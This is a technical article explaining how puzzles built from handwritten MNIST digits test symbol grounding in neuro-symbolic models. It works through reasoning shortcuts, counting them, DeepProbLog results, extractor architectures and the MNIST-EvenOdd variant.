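# Arithmetic and Logic Puzzles Made of MNIST Digits as Tests of Symbol Grounding

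## What a digit puzzle tests

A digit puzzle is a small machine-learning task that uses pictures of handwritten digits. The model receives two or more pictures and has to give an answer that depends on the digits in them, such as their sum or whether the equation they form is true. Training provides the correct answer for each set of pictures, but not the digit each picture shows. Researchers then check whether the model has learned to recognise the digits or has assigned them other values that produce the same answers. The puzzles belong to neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rule-based reasoning.

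The pictures come from MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels and labelled with the correct digit. MNIST remixes older collections from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had gathered handwriting from Census Bureau employees and high-school students. Recognising these digits is easy by modern standards, and a network trained on the labels gets well over 99% of them right. A digit puzzle makes the task harder by withholding the labels, so the network has to learn to recognise digits indirectly, from the puzzle's answers.

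### Symbol grounding

Researchers say these puzzles test symbol grounding, which means connecting a symbol inside a model to the thing in the world it stands for. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols of a formal system could have a meaning intrinsic to the system, rather than one "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". A program can manipulate the token "4" correctly without connecting it to a written four. Harnad compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more entries.

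*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes Harnad's symbol grounding problem from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, though many readers take the first as an elaboration of the second. In Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a person follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding any of them. Searle's criticism covers neural networks as well as symbolic programs, while Harnad's problem concerns only symbolic programs, and Harnad hoped to solve it by combining the two.

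Digit puzzles combine neural networks with symbolic systems, but not in the way Harnad had in mind. He wanted a hybrid in which symbols develop from sensory categories, with no autonomous symbolic module. In most digit puzzles, a programmer writes the symbolic part separately and names its symbols in advance. A neural network then links those symbols to images, so they are connected to something other than more symbols. It is still an open question whether the network has linked "4" to pictures of fours or to pictures of something else.

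Researchers disagree about what counts as success in symbol grounding. In *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, Bembenek and Murray (2024) found that some accept any workable mapping from images to symbols that generalises, while others want one particular mapping. Bembenek and Murray propose calling a model output correct on an input if its final answer is right, and symbol correct if its intermediate symbols match the true ones. A model that adds a handwritten 3 and 5 but reads both as fours is output correct, because 4 + 4 = 3 + 5, but not symbol correct.

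The distinction matters in practice when the task changes. Bembenek and Murray point out that replacing the plus sign in a symbol-correct adder's rule with a minus sign turns it into a subtractor without further training. After the same change, the model that reads 3 and 5 as two fours would answer 0 instead of −2.

### The set-up that the puzzles share

A neural network called the concept extractor takes in the images and assigns a probability to each possible value of each digit. These values are the concepts. A rule then turns the concepts into the label, which is the answer to the puzzle. In the simplest case, the label is the sum of the two digits. Training compares the predicted label with the correct one and adjusts the network to reduce the error. If a pair of images has the label 9, the adjustment favours pairs of values that add up to 9. There are ten such pairs, from (0,9) to (9,0),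 and the label is equally consistent with all of them.

The extractor can be a shared classifier or a joint extractor, and the choice matters a great deal. A shared classifier applies the same network to each image separately, so it reads a digit the same way in every position. A joint extractor processes all the images at once and may read a digit differently depending on its neighbours.

There are four main ways to train a network through a rule, which Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe side by side:

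- Probabilistic logic, as in the system DeepProbLog, adds up the probabilities of all concept combinations that yield the right label, and training raises that total.
- The semantic loss is a penalty on a network that predicts both concepts and label, and it grows with the probability that the network gives to concepts inconsistent with the label.
- Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic to convert the rule into a formula whose value, between 0 and 1, measures how well the predictions satisfy it, and training raises that value.
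- Abductive learning works backwards from the right label to the concept values that would produce it and lie closest to the network's current guess, and then trains the network on those values as if they were true.

These four methods differ in speed and in how they treat uncertain predictions, but when the extractor is certain of every digit, they all follow the ordinary rule and therefore agree. If the extractor confidently misreads digits in a way that still yields the right label on all the training data, it satisfies all four methods, and switching between them won't correct the misreading.

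### Why researchers use digits

When a model learns the wrong concepts from photographs of real scenes, it is hard to tell why, because the images themselves may be difficult. MNIST digits are easy to recognize, so a failure probably comes from the puzzle's rule or the training data. Each digit also has a known label, which an experimenter can withhold during training and then use to evaluate the result.

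The experimenter also controls which combinations of digits appear. A training set may contain all 100 ordered pairs of digits or only a handful. The combinations that appear in the training data are called its support. The data generators in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) let users set the support for training and hold back other combinations for testing.

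Finally, one can list the possible misreadings. A digit mapping is a table that gives the value the model assigns to each true digit. A shared classifier for ten digits has 10<sup>10</sup> possible mappings. A joint extractor, which reads digits in pairs, can map each of the 100 pairs to any of 100 pairs, so it has 100<sup>100</sup>. Simple arithmetic often eliminates nearly all of these candidates. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) uses MNIST arithmetic for similar reasons. The symmetries of the rule can be computed over the whole range of digits, the training loss has an exact formula, and training does not depend on a hand-picked data split. Theoretical predictions can therefore be compared directly with the behaviour of trained networks.

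### Reasoning shortcuts and how to count them

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. Unlike an ordinary training error, which more training can reduce, a shortcut already achieves the best possible score, so the training objective does nothing to correct it.

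For digits the definition takes a simple form. Let *g* be a combination of true digits, such as (4,5), and let *β* be the rule, so that *β*(4,5) = 9 for addition. Let *α* be a mapping from true digits to the values that the model assigns. The intended mapping leaves every digit as it is. Any other *α* is a reasoning shortcut if

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the support.}$$

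The number of shortcuts is therefore the number of mappings that pass this test, minus the intended one:

$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\Big\{ \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \ \text{ for all } g \in \mathrm{supp}(G) \Big\} \; - \; 1$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of mappings that the extractor can learn, and supp(*G*) is the support. The term in braces is 1 for a mapping that gives the right label on every combination in the support and 0 otherwise. The 2023 version of the formula omits the "minus one", so it also counts the intended mapping. A puzzle without shortcuts therefore scores 1 on that version and 0 on this one.

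The formula assumes that an image determines its digit and that the digits determine the label. MNIST arithmetic satisfies both assumptions, apart from some illegible handwriting. The formula also covers only mappings that give every image of a digit the same single value, while a real network might spread probability over several values. This restriction matters little for the probabilistic methods. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under the same assumptions, every such mixed solution that fits the labels perfectly is a blend of single-value mappings that also fit them. If the intended mapping is the only single-value mapping that fits, no mixed solution can fit the labels perfectly.

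*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model sees three images and is given only the rule that the first two digits add up to the third, not the value of the sum. A model can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. Suppose that the same classifier reads all three images and trains on every true equation of this kind. Because 0 + 0 = 0 is among them, it must assign 0 to the digit 0. Because 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on are also among them, the value it assigns to any digit *n* must be *n* times the value it assigns to 1. If it assigned 2 or more to the digit 1, it would have to assign at least 18 to the digit 9, which is impossible for a single digit. The digit 1 can therefore be read only as 0 or 1, which leaves two mappings, the correct one and the shortcut that reads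 every image as 0. This single shortcut is still a problem because a network can reach it by ignoring its input.

### A worked example with four digits

The smallest instructive case comes from Marconato and colleagues' 2026 overview. A shared classifier trains on just two pairs, (4,5) with the label 9 and (2,3) with the label 5. The intended mapping fits. So does this one:

2 → 4, 3 → 1, 4 → 3, 5 → 6

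The model then computes 3 + 6 = 9 for the pair (4,5) and 4 + 1 = 5 for the pair (2,3), so both sums match their labels even though the model has misread all four digits.

Many other mappings do equally well. The values for 4 and 5 only have to add up to 9, which they can do in ten ways, and the values for 2 and 3 have to add up to 5, which they can do in six. The pairs have no digit in common, so the two choices are independent and there are 60 mappings, of which 59 are shortcuts.

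Adding the pair (5,5) with the label 10 and the pair (5,3) with the label 8 removes all 59 shortcuts and leaves only the intended mapping, without labeling any individual image. The pair (5,5) contains one unknown twice, so the model has to read 5 as 5. The pair (4,5) then forces it to read 4 as 4, and (5,3) forces it to read 3 as 3. With 3 fixed, (2,3) forces it to read 2 as 2.

This chain of deductions works only because a 5 has the same value wherever it occurs. A joint extractor can give a 5 different values in different pairs. It can read (4,5) as (3,6) and (5,5) as (1,9), and nothing in the labels connects the two readings. The table gives the number of mappings that fit, including the intended one. For the joint extractor, it counts mappings only over the pairs that occur in training.

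| Training pairs | Shared classifier | Joint extractor |
|---|---|---|
| (4,5) and (2,3) | 60 | 60 |
| The same, with (5,5) added | 6 | 540 |
| The same, with (5,5) and (5,3) added | 1 | 4,860 |

The extra pairs that rescue the shared classifier only give the joint extractor more combinations to misread.

### What the number of shortcuts depends on

Marconato and colleagues identified four factors in 2023, each corresponding to a part of the formula: the rule, the support, the training objective and the family of mappings the extractor can learn. The worked example showed the effects of the support and the learnable mappings.

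A stricter rule also lowers the number of possible mappings. If the model has to predict the product of the two digits as well as their sum, (4,5) carries the labels 9 and 20, and (2,3) carries 5 and 6. Four of the original 60 mappings then remain, because exchanging 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product, and the same goes for 2 and 3. Marconato and colleagues write in the 2026 overview that only the intended mapping remains, which isn't quite right for these two training pairs. A rule that depends on the order of the digits would do better. If the label were the two-digit number that the images spell out, 45 or 23, each digit would have only one possible value.

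The training objective matters because it can require more than correct labels. For example, the mapping 2 → 4, 3 → 1, 4 → 5, 5 → 4 also fits the original two pairs, but it assigns the value 4 to both twos and fives. If the model also has to redraw each image from its assigned value, it can't do so reliably, because the value 4 could stand for either a two or a five. This reconstruction requirement penalises the mapping, but it doesn't penalise one that gives each digit its own wrong value.

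Counting shortcuts by hand is feasible for four digits but soon becomes impractical for more. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the search for shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem, which means finding values that meet a list of conditions. It proves that deciding whether a puzzle is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete and that counting them is #P-complete, so the work can grow very quickly with the size of the puzzle. Checking only for pairs of digits that could be swapped can miss shortcuts. The paper constructs a puzzle where no two values can be swapped, but three or more can rotate among themselves. Researchers therefore use automated counting tools.

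The number of shortcuts describes what the training data permit, not what a network will learn. A network with 59 shortcuts available may still learn the intended mapping, and nothing suggests that all 60 solutions are equally likely. A count of zero is more informative, at least for the probabilistic methods, because any network that fits the labels perfectly must then have read the training digits correctly. If the count is above zero, researchers have to train models to find out which mappings they learn.

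### Measuring what a model has learned

Label accuracy is the share of puzzles that the model answers correctly. Concept accuracy is the share of digits that it reads correctly, which researchers check against the true digits they withheld from training. Some papers instead report the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's readings of a value that are right with the share of that value's true instances that it finds. High label accuracy with low concept accuracy is the usual sign of a shortcut.

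A confusion matrix shows which digits the model has mixed up. It has a row for each true digit and a column for each value the model assigns, and each cell records how often that digit receives that value. If the model has learned the intended mapping, all the counts are on the diagonal. If it swaps 4 and 5, the counts for those digits are in row 4, column 5 and row 5, column 4. If it gives 2 and 5 the same value, the counts for both digits are in the same column.

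This last pattern is collapse, the use of fewer values than there are true digits. Bortolotti and colleagues measure it with the score

$$\mathrm{Cls} = 1 - \frac{p}{m}$$

where *m* is the number of columns in the confusion matrix and *p* is the number of columns with at least one entry above zero. In other words, *p* counts the different values that the model uses. The matrix has a column for every value that occurs either among the true digits in the test data or among the model's predictions. A score of 0 means that the model uses all of these values, and a score close to 1 means that it uses very few of them.

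The following table applies these measures to four mappings from the worked example. All four give the right label on both (4,5) and (2,3).

| Values assigned to 2, 3, 4, 5 | Digits read correctly | *p* | *m* | Collapse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 (intended) | 4 of 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 5, 4 (two swaps) | 0 of 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4, 1, 5, 4 (2 and 5 merged) | 0 of 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.40 |
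| 4, 1, 3, 6 (all different) | 0 of 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.33 |

The mapping with two swaps gets every digit wrong but has the same collapse score as the intended one, because the score depends on how many values the model uses, not on which digit gets which value. When two digits trade values, each value still belongs to exactly one digit, so no column of the matrix becomes empty, *p* equals *m*, and the score is 0. The same is true of any longer rotation among the digits.

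The last row of the table shows the opposite weakness. No two digits share a value there, but the score is above zero because the model uses 1 and 6, which don't occur among the true digits, and never uses 2 or 5. The score is also sensitive to noise. A single misreading in an otherwise empty column makes a collapsed model look slightly less collapsed, so the score is best read alongside the confusion matrix it comes from.

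Trained networks do produce the pattern that the collapse score misses. Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on images of four binary digits, labeled by whether the number of ones was odd. The model reached 99% label accuracy with a collapse score of only 0.01, but its concept accuracy was 51%, about what random guessing would give.

Testing a model on new combinations of digits can also expose a shortcut, and it requires only labels. Researchers call this an out-of-distribution test because the combinations or rules were absent from training. The mapping 2 → 4, 3 → 1, 4 → 3, 5 → 6 gives 10 for the unseen pair (2,5), where the right answer is 7. The mapping with two swaps is harder to catch because it gives the correct sum for that pair, 3 + 4 = 7, and for (3,4). It fails on (2,4), where it gives 8 instead of 6, but a test set with too few new pairs could miss that error.

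If the true digits are unavailable, one can train several models on the same puzzle and compare the digits they assign to each image. Models that have learned different shortcuts will disagree about the digits while agreeing about the puzzle's labels. Agreement about the digits is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the models may have learned the same shortcut.

Swaps are also easier to repair than collapse. If a shared classifier has only shuffled the digits, a few labeled images are enough to work out which value stands for which digit, and one can then rename the values without retraining the network. If it gives twos and fives the same value, renaming can't help, because the value doesn't show which of the two digits was in the picture.

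## Adding two digits when every pair is shown

MNIST-Addition is one of the most widely used digit puzzles. The model receives images of two handwritten digits, and the label is their sum, from 0 to 18. In the standard version, the training data contain all 100 ordered pairs of digits, so the support is as large as possible. Whether a network can learn the digits from the sums alone then depends mainly on whether it processes the images separately or together.

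### DeepProbLog

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, introduced the puzzle to demonstrate a new programming language of the same name. It builds on ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. In DeepProbLog, a neural network can supply those probabilities. Apart from the declaration of the network, the addition program is a single clause, shown here with its variables renamed:

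`addition(Image1,Image2,Sum) :- digit(Image1,A), digit(Image2,B), Sum is A+B.`

The symbol `:-` means "if". Two images have a given sum if the first shows the digit A, the second shows the digit B, and A and B add up to that sum. The program supplies the arithmetic, so training only has to fit `digit`, a small convolutional network that takes one image and outputs a probability for each value from 0 to 9. Both images go through this shared classifier.

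Manhaeve and colleagues compared this DeepProbLog model with an ordinary convolutional network that received both images side by side and chose one of the 19 possible sums, with no built-in knowledge of addition. DeepProbLog learned faster and was more accurate. A second baseline applied the same convolutional layers to each image separately before combining the results. It did better than the plain network but still learned more slowly and was less accurate than DeepProbLog.

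In a longer version of the paper, published in a journal in 2021, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with different amounts of training data. The table shows the percentage of test sums each model got right.

| Training pairs | Convolutional network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.46 | 97.20 |
| 3,000 | 78.32 | 92.18 |
| 300 | 23.64 | 67.19 |

The gap widens as data become scarce because the convolutional network has to learn the sum of each of 100 digit pairs, while DeepProbLog's network only has to learn ten digits. With 300 examples, DeepProbLog's results varied between runs, with a spread of 25 percentage points around the average. The digit network had only about 44,000 parameters, so these figures are a poor guide to what is achievable now.

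The table doesn't include digit accuracy, but another experiment tested it indirectly. Manhaeve and colleagues used the network from the single-digit task, without further training, to add two-digit numbers. It got 93.36% of the sums right, compared with 95.16% for a model trained on two-digit numbers. Adding two-digit numbers takes four correct readings instead of two, so if errors are independent, accuracy should be about 97.20% squared, or 94.5%. The network's 93.36% is close to that, which would be hard to explain if it had learned the wrong values for the digits.

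### How a sum teaches digits

For addition, it is easy to write out the total probability that DeepProbLog's training raises. If the network gives the value *a* a probability of *p*<sub>1</sub>(*a*) for the first image and the value *b* a probability of *p*<sub>2</sub>(*b*) for the second, the probability of the label *y* is

$$P(y \mid x_1, x_2) = \sum_{a+b=y} p_1(a)\, p_2(b)$$

Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5, so the label is 8. For the first image, the network gives a probability of 0.5 to 3, 0.3 to 4 and 0.2 to 9. For the second, it gives 0.6 to 5, 0.2 to 4 and 0.2 to 9. Only two of these pairs add up to 8. The pair (3,5) has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and (4,4) has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The label 8 therefore has a probability of 0.36, of which (3,5) contributes 83% and (4,4) 17%.

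The network computes a raw score for each value and converts the scores into probabilities. Each update changes a value's score in proportion to the value's share of the credit minus its current probability.

| Image | Value | Current probability | Share of the credit | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.50 | 0.83 | Up |
| First | 4 | 0.30 | 0.17 | Down |
| First | 9 | 0.20 | 0 | Down |
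| Second | 5 | 0.60 | 0.83 | Up |
| Second | 4 | 0.20 | 0.17 | Slightly down |
| Second | 9 | 0.20 | 0 | Down |

The effect is the same as if someone had annotated the first image as "83% three, 17% four". But the annotation comes from the network's own guesses, so it can be wrong. If the images had shown two fours, the label would still have been 8, and the same update would have made the network more confident in its mistake.

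Other pairs can correct such mistakes. A sum of 0 can only come from (0,0) and a sum of 18 only from (9,9), so these labels identify both digits. Once the network recognises zeros, the sum of any pair containing a zero gives the other digit.

DeepProbLog automates this calculation for any program. It turns the program into a circuit of additions and multiplications, which gives the probability of the label and its derivative with respect to each of the network's outputs. Standard backpropagation then uses those derivatives to adjust the network's weights. Single-digit addition needs only 19 circuits, one for each possible sum, and the 2019 version stores them for reuse.

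### Why reading one image at a time rules out shortcuts

Let *α* be the digit mapping of a shared classifier, and suppose it gives the right sum for every pair. The training data include pairs of equal digits. A pair (*d*,*d*) has the label 2*d*, so

$$\alpha(d) + \alpha(d) = 2d, \quad \text{which gives} \quad \alpha(d) = d.$$

This holds for all ten digits, so the intended mapping is the only one that fits. Marconato and colleagues gave this argument, which uses only ten of the 100 pairs, in their 2023 paper.

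The argument doesn't apply directly to two separate networks, one for each position, because they could read the same digit differently. Call their mappings *α*<sub>1</sub> and *α*<sub>2</sub>. If they give the right sum for every pair, then *α*<sub>1</sub>(*a*) + *α*<sub>2</sub>(*b*) = *a* + *b* for all *a* and *b*. Rearranging gives

$$\alpha_1(a) - a = b - \alpha_2(b).$$

The left side depends only on *a* and the right side only on *b*, so both must equal some constant *c*. The network for the first position therefore reads every digit *c* too high, and the other network reads every digit *c* too low. If *c* were 1, the first network would have to read a 9 as 10, and if *c* were −1, it would have to read a 0 as −1. Neither value is available, and any other nonzero *c* causes the same problem, so two separate networks have no shortcut either.

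The second proof depends on the limited range of values. If the networks could output any integer, reading the first digit as one more than its value and the second as one less would fit every label. Both proofs also depend on pairs that a restricted training set might leave out.

### From perfect labels to nearly perfect ones

Real networks don't get every label right, so it's useful to know how many digits a model can misread when it makes few mistakes on the sums. Wang and colleagues answered this question in 2023 for a broad class of rules. Their condition, k-unambiguity, applies to a rule *β* that takes *k* inputs with the same set of possible values. The rule is k-unambiguous if filling all *k* places with one value never gives the same label as filling them with another:

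$$\beta(d, \ldots, d) \neq \beta(e, \ldots, e) \quad \text{whenever } d \neq e.$$

Addition meets this condition because adding a digit to itself gives a different sum for each digit. XOR does not, because it gives 0 for both two zeros and two ones.

For a shared classifier and independently drawn images, Wang and colleagues showed that the digit error rate *R* is at most on the order of the label error rate *R*<sub>L</sub> raised to the power 1/*k*. The case of two digits shows why. Let *q<sub>de</sub>* be the probability that a random image shows *d* and the classifier reads it as *e*. With probability *q<sub>de</sub>*<sup>2</sup>, this happens to both images, and the label is then wrong. There are 90 ways to misread a digit, and their probabilities add up to *R*. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, so

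$$R_L \;\geq\; \sum_{d \neq e} q_{de}^2 \;\geq\; \frac{R^2}{90}, \quad \text{or} \quad R \leq \sqrt{90\, R_L}.$$

The bound guarantees that the digit error goes to zero as the label error does, but it is loose. For a label error of 0.1%, it guarantees only that the digit error is below 30%.

Addition gives a much tighter bound. If the classifier misreads exactly one of the two digits, the sum is always wrong, so *R*<sub>L</sub> is at least 2*R*(1 − *R*). If the sum is wrong 1% of the time, the digit error must be either below about 0.5% or above about 99.5%. The earlier bound rules out the higher range, because a digit error of 99.5% would cause a label error of at least 1.1%. A shared classifier with 99% label accuracy therefore has a digit accuracy of about 99.5% or more.

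These results come from training on correct labels. Manhaeve and colleagues also tested the effect of noisy labels by replacing some of the training sums with random numbers from 0 to 18. With 60% of the labels replaced, DeepProbLog still got 92.90% of clean test sums right, while the convolutional network's accuracy fell to 52.67%. With 80% replaced, DeepProbLog got 46.42% right and the convolutional network got 8.79%.

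Random replacements do limited damage because they are spread evenly over 19 sums. Even when 80% of the labels are random, a pair is labeled with its correct sum about 24% of the time and with each wrong sum only about 4% of the time. At that noise level, DeepProbLog's accuracy rose to 73.22% when the program included the share of random labels as a parameter to learn, which the model estimated at 80.3%.

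### What a joint extractor can get away with

Neither proof covers a joint extractor, whose reading of a digit can change with the digit beside it. Nine ordered pairs add up to 8, from (0,8) to (8,0). The extractor can read each of them as any of the nine and still give the right label, which allows 9<sup>9</sup> different ways of handling this sum alone. If *N<sub>y</sub>* is the number of ordered pairs with the sum *y*, the total number of mappings that get every label right is

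$$\prod_{y=0}^{18} N_y^{\,N_y} \;=\; 10^{10} \prod_{n=1}^{9} n^{2n} \;\approx\; 4.7 \times 10^{78}.$$

All but one of these mappings are shortcuts. A mapping chosen at random from the set gets only 19 of the 100 pairs right on average, one for each sum. One shortcut maps every pair with the sum 8 to (4,4) and uses a single pair for each of the other sums too. A network with this mapping is in effect a classifier of sums, like DeepProbLog's original baseline, except that it outputs each sum as a pair of digits.

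More training data can't remove these shortcuts, because the training set already contains every pair. Requiring the model to redraw the images from its readings removes only some of them. The extractor must then read different pairs differently, but it can still swap the readings of pairs with the same sum, which leaves about 1.2 × 10<sup>49</sup> mappings.

Marconato and colleagues tested whether networks learn such mappings. Their joint extractor took the two digits as a single wide image and output probabilities for both positions. For each of three training methods, they trained models from different random starting points until they had 30 that fitted the labels almost perfectly, with a likelihood of at least 0.95. They then repeated the experiment with a network that processed each digit separately.

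| Training method | Joint extractor: models with a shortcut | Digits processed separately: models with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 96.7% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 82.9% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 0% |

This explains why MNIST-Addition can be described either as free of shortcuts or as an example of how common they are. The task has no shortcuts with a shared classifier or two separate networks, but it does have them with a joint extractor. A claim that it has none therefore needs to specify the extractor.

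In a more recent experiment, most of the baseline models again predicted sums accurately but identified digits poorly. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) used a version of the task in which the two digits come in a fixed order that the sum doesn't reveal. Four of the five baseline models got between 98.5% and 99.1% of the sums right, but their F1 scores for the digits were only 0.21 to 0.27. The fifth, a modified version of DeepProbLog, had a similar F1 score and got only 52.6% of the sums right.

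Song and Hoehndorf were mainly concerned with position swaps, such as reading (3,5) as (5,3). A network that receives only one image can't make this swap systematically, because it has no information about the other digit. The results therefore suggest that the extractor receives both images. The F1 scores are also close to the 19% accuracy of a random label-perfect mapping, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

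Song and Hoehndorf's remedy was to add a prior, a preference that makes some readings more probable than others before training starts. The prior included the correct order of the digits, and it raised the F1 score of the network's own readings to 0.50. When they chose the most probable digits using the network's output, the prior and the predicted sum together, the score reached 0.915, and nine of ten runs scored above 0.85. Without the information about order, the F1 score of the network's readings fell to 0.26. The prior works because it supplies the order of the digits, which the sums leave out, so it wouldn't help with data that have no fixed order.

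### Sums and products in trained networks

*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* compares a shared classifier with two separate networks, using ten models for each combination of architecture and label rule (sum or product). Each model was trained on 6,000 random, unrestricted pairs and tested on the same set, which contained 20 examples of each of the 100 digit pairs. Each row of the table combines the 20,000 answers from ten models.

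| Rule and architecture | Both digits right | A digit wrong, label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, shared classifier | 19,353 | 0 | 647 |
| Sum, separate networks | 19,312 | 1 | 687 |
| Product, shared classifier | 19,398 | 94 | 508 |
| Product, separate networks | 19,264 | 101 | 635 |

The results for sums agree with the two proofs. Only one of 40,000 answers had the right sum but the wrong digits. In that answer, a model read (2,7) as (7,2). To keep a sum correct after misreading one digit, a model has to misread the other by the same amount in the opposite direction, which rarely happens by chance.

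A shared classifier has no shortcut with products either, because the pair (*d*,*d*) has the label *d*<sup>2</sup>, which identifies *d*. The paper still calls each of the 94 misreadings a shortcut, but they are occasional errors on individual images rather than a systematic digit mapping. All of them occurred where the product was 0. When one digit is 0, misreading the other doesn't change the product.

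Training also provides very little correction in these cases. The model calculates the probability of a product of 0 as

$$P(0 \mid x_1, x_2) = 1 - \big(1 - p_1(0)\big)\big(1 - p_2(0)\big).$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the first digit being a zero, the probability of the label is already at least 0.99, whatever the prediction for the second digit. Changing the second prediction can hardly raise the label's probability, so the update to that prediction is close to zero.

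A further experiment changed the multiplication table so that 7 played the role of zero. Ten new models produced 33 answers with the right label and a wrong digit, all where the label was 7. The errors moved with the rule, so the shape of a handwritten zero had not caused them.

Chance misreadings explain most of these errors, but perhaps not all. On the original product task, the models with a shared classifier averaged 9.4 such errors. They would have averaged 6.2 if each model had misread the two digits independently at its usual rates. Providing the true digits for a quarter of the training pairs with a product of 0 didn't reduce the number of errors. One likely reason is that the classifier already learns each digit well from its many pairings with digits other than zero.

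### Early failures in DeepProbLog's other tasks

The 2019 version of the DeepProbLog paper also includes tasks where the labels don't determine the concepts. In one of them, the sum is given as a third image instead of a number. A shared classifier can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0, and Manhaeve and colleagues found that the network quickly learned to do so.

Adding a penalty to the training objective fixed the problem. The penalty averages the network's output probabilities over a small batch of images and measures how evenly they are spread across the ten values. It is highest when the network gives every image the same value, so it discourages collapse. At the lowest strength tested, the network still read every image as 0. At twice that strength, some runs succeeded and others failed, and at four times that strength, the network consistently learned the right digits. The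 penalty is needed only until the network begins to recognise the digits.

Another task used computer-generated pictures of two different coins, labeled by whether the coins showed the same side. Two networks each had to identify one coin and classify it as heads or tails. Either network could learn either coin, and both could swap heads and tails. This gives four solutions that fit the labels equally well, only one of which is intended.

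Of 100 runs, 56 found no satisfactory solution, 11 found the intended one and 33 found one of the other three. The intended solution made up a quarter of the 44 successful runs, as expected if the four solutions were equally likely. Adding ten examples that also identified the side of one coin raised the number of runs that found the intended solution to 92.

### Long numbers as a test of speed

Researchers also use MNIST-Addition with longer numbers to test how well a neuro-symbolic system scales, which has little to do with symbol grounding. Two numbers of *N* digits each have 10<sup>2*N*</sup> possible readings, so a system can't simply list them all. One possible way around this is to add as taught in school, working through the columns from right to left, so that only the carry passes from one column to the next.

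*DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to a system that treats a logical proof as a series of decisions. One version uses dynamic programming, which solves each intermediate step once and reuses the result. This version handled numbers of up to 500 digits. None of the six earlier systems in the comparison finished training on 100-digit numbers within the 24-hour limit.

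The table shows the results for the dynamic programming version. The last column gives the digit accuracy that would produce each sum accuracy if errors were independent and a sum were correct only when every digit was correct.

| Digits per number | Sum accuracy | Training time (minutes) | Implied digit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.0% | 25 | 99.2% |
| 15 | 80.8% | 42 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 37.8% | 106 | 99.5% |
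| 200 | 23.2% | 128 | 99.6% |
| 500 | 6.0% | 469 | 99.7% |

Adding two 500-digit numbers requires reading 1,000 digits correctly, so even a sum accuracy of 6% implies a high digit accuracy. A classifier with a digit accuracy of 99.07% would get only 0.009% of these sums right. Digit accuracies inferred from sum accuracy are rough, especially for the longest numbers, where sum accuracy varied by about five percentage points between runs.

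A second version of the system, which learns from sampled proofs instead of calculating exactly, did almost as well on short numbers. It got 76.9% of sums right with 15-digit numbers but none with numbers of 100 digits or more. Jiao and colleagues attribute the failure to the huge number of possible combinations, which caused training to converge on a poor solution.

Their main comparison reports sum accuracy and training time but not concept accuracy, which is also missing from the tables for ordinary addition in the 2019 DeepProbLog paper. The omission matters little if the system reads each image separately and training covers enough combinations, because high sum accuracy then requires correct digits. If the network sees several images at once, sum accuracy is almost no evidence that it identifies the digits correctly, so researchers have to measure concept accuracy directly.

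## Adding digits when most pairs are withheld

MNIST-EvenOdd is a version of MNIST-Addition in which the model sees only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits during training. Eight of the pairs contain only even digits and eight contain only odd ones. They come from the following sums, each of which appears in both orders:

| Even digits | Odd digits |
|---|---|
| 0 + 6 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 3 + 7 = 10 |
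| 4 + 6 = 10 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| 4 + 8 = 12 | 3 + 9 = 12 |

MNIST-EvenOdd includes all ten digits in its training data, but the only labels are the sums 6, 10 and 12. The training data has no pairs of equal digits, which in the full puzzle force a shared classifier to read each digit correctly. Without them, the classifier can get every training sum right while misreading all ten digits.

### Solving for the shortcuts

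Let *c*<sub>0</sub> be the value that the classifier assigns to a 0, *c*<sub>2</sub> the value it assigns to a 2, and so on. To get the even sums right, the values must satisfy

$$c_0 + c_6 = 6, \quad c_4 + c_6 = 10, \quad c_2 + c_8 = 10, \quad c_4 + c_8 = 12.$$

There are four equations for five unknowns, so one value is free and determines the rest. If *c*<sub>0</sub> = *t*, the solution is

$$(c_0, c_2, c_4, c_6, c_8) = (t,\; 2+t,\; 4+t,\; 6-t,\; 8-t).$$

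Every value has to be between 0 and 9. The value for 0 rules out a negative *t*, and the value for 4 rules out a *t* above 5. This leaves six solutions. The intended one is *t* = 0, and the other five are shortcuts.

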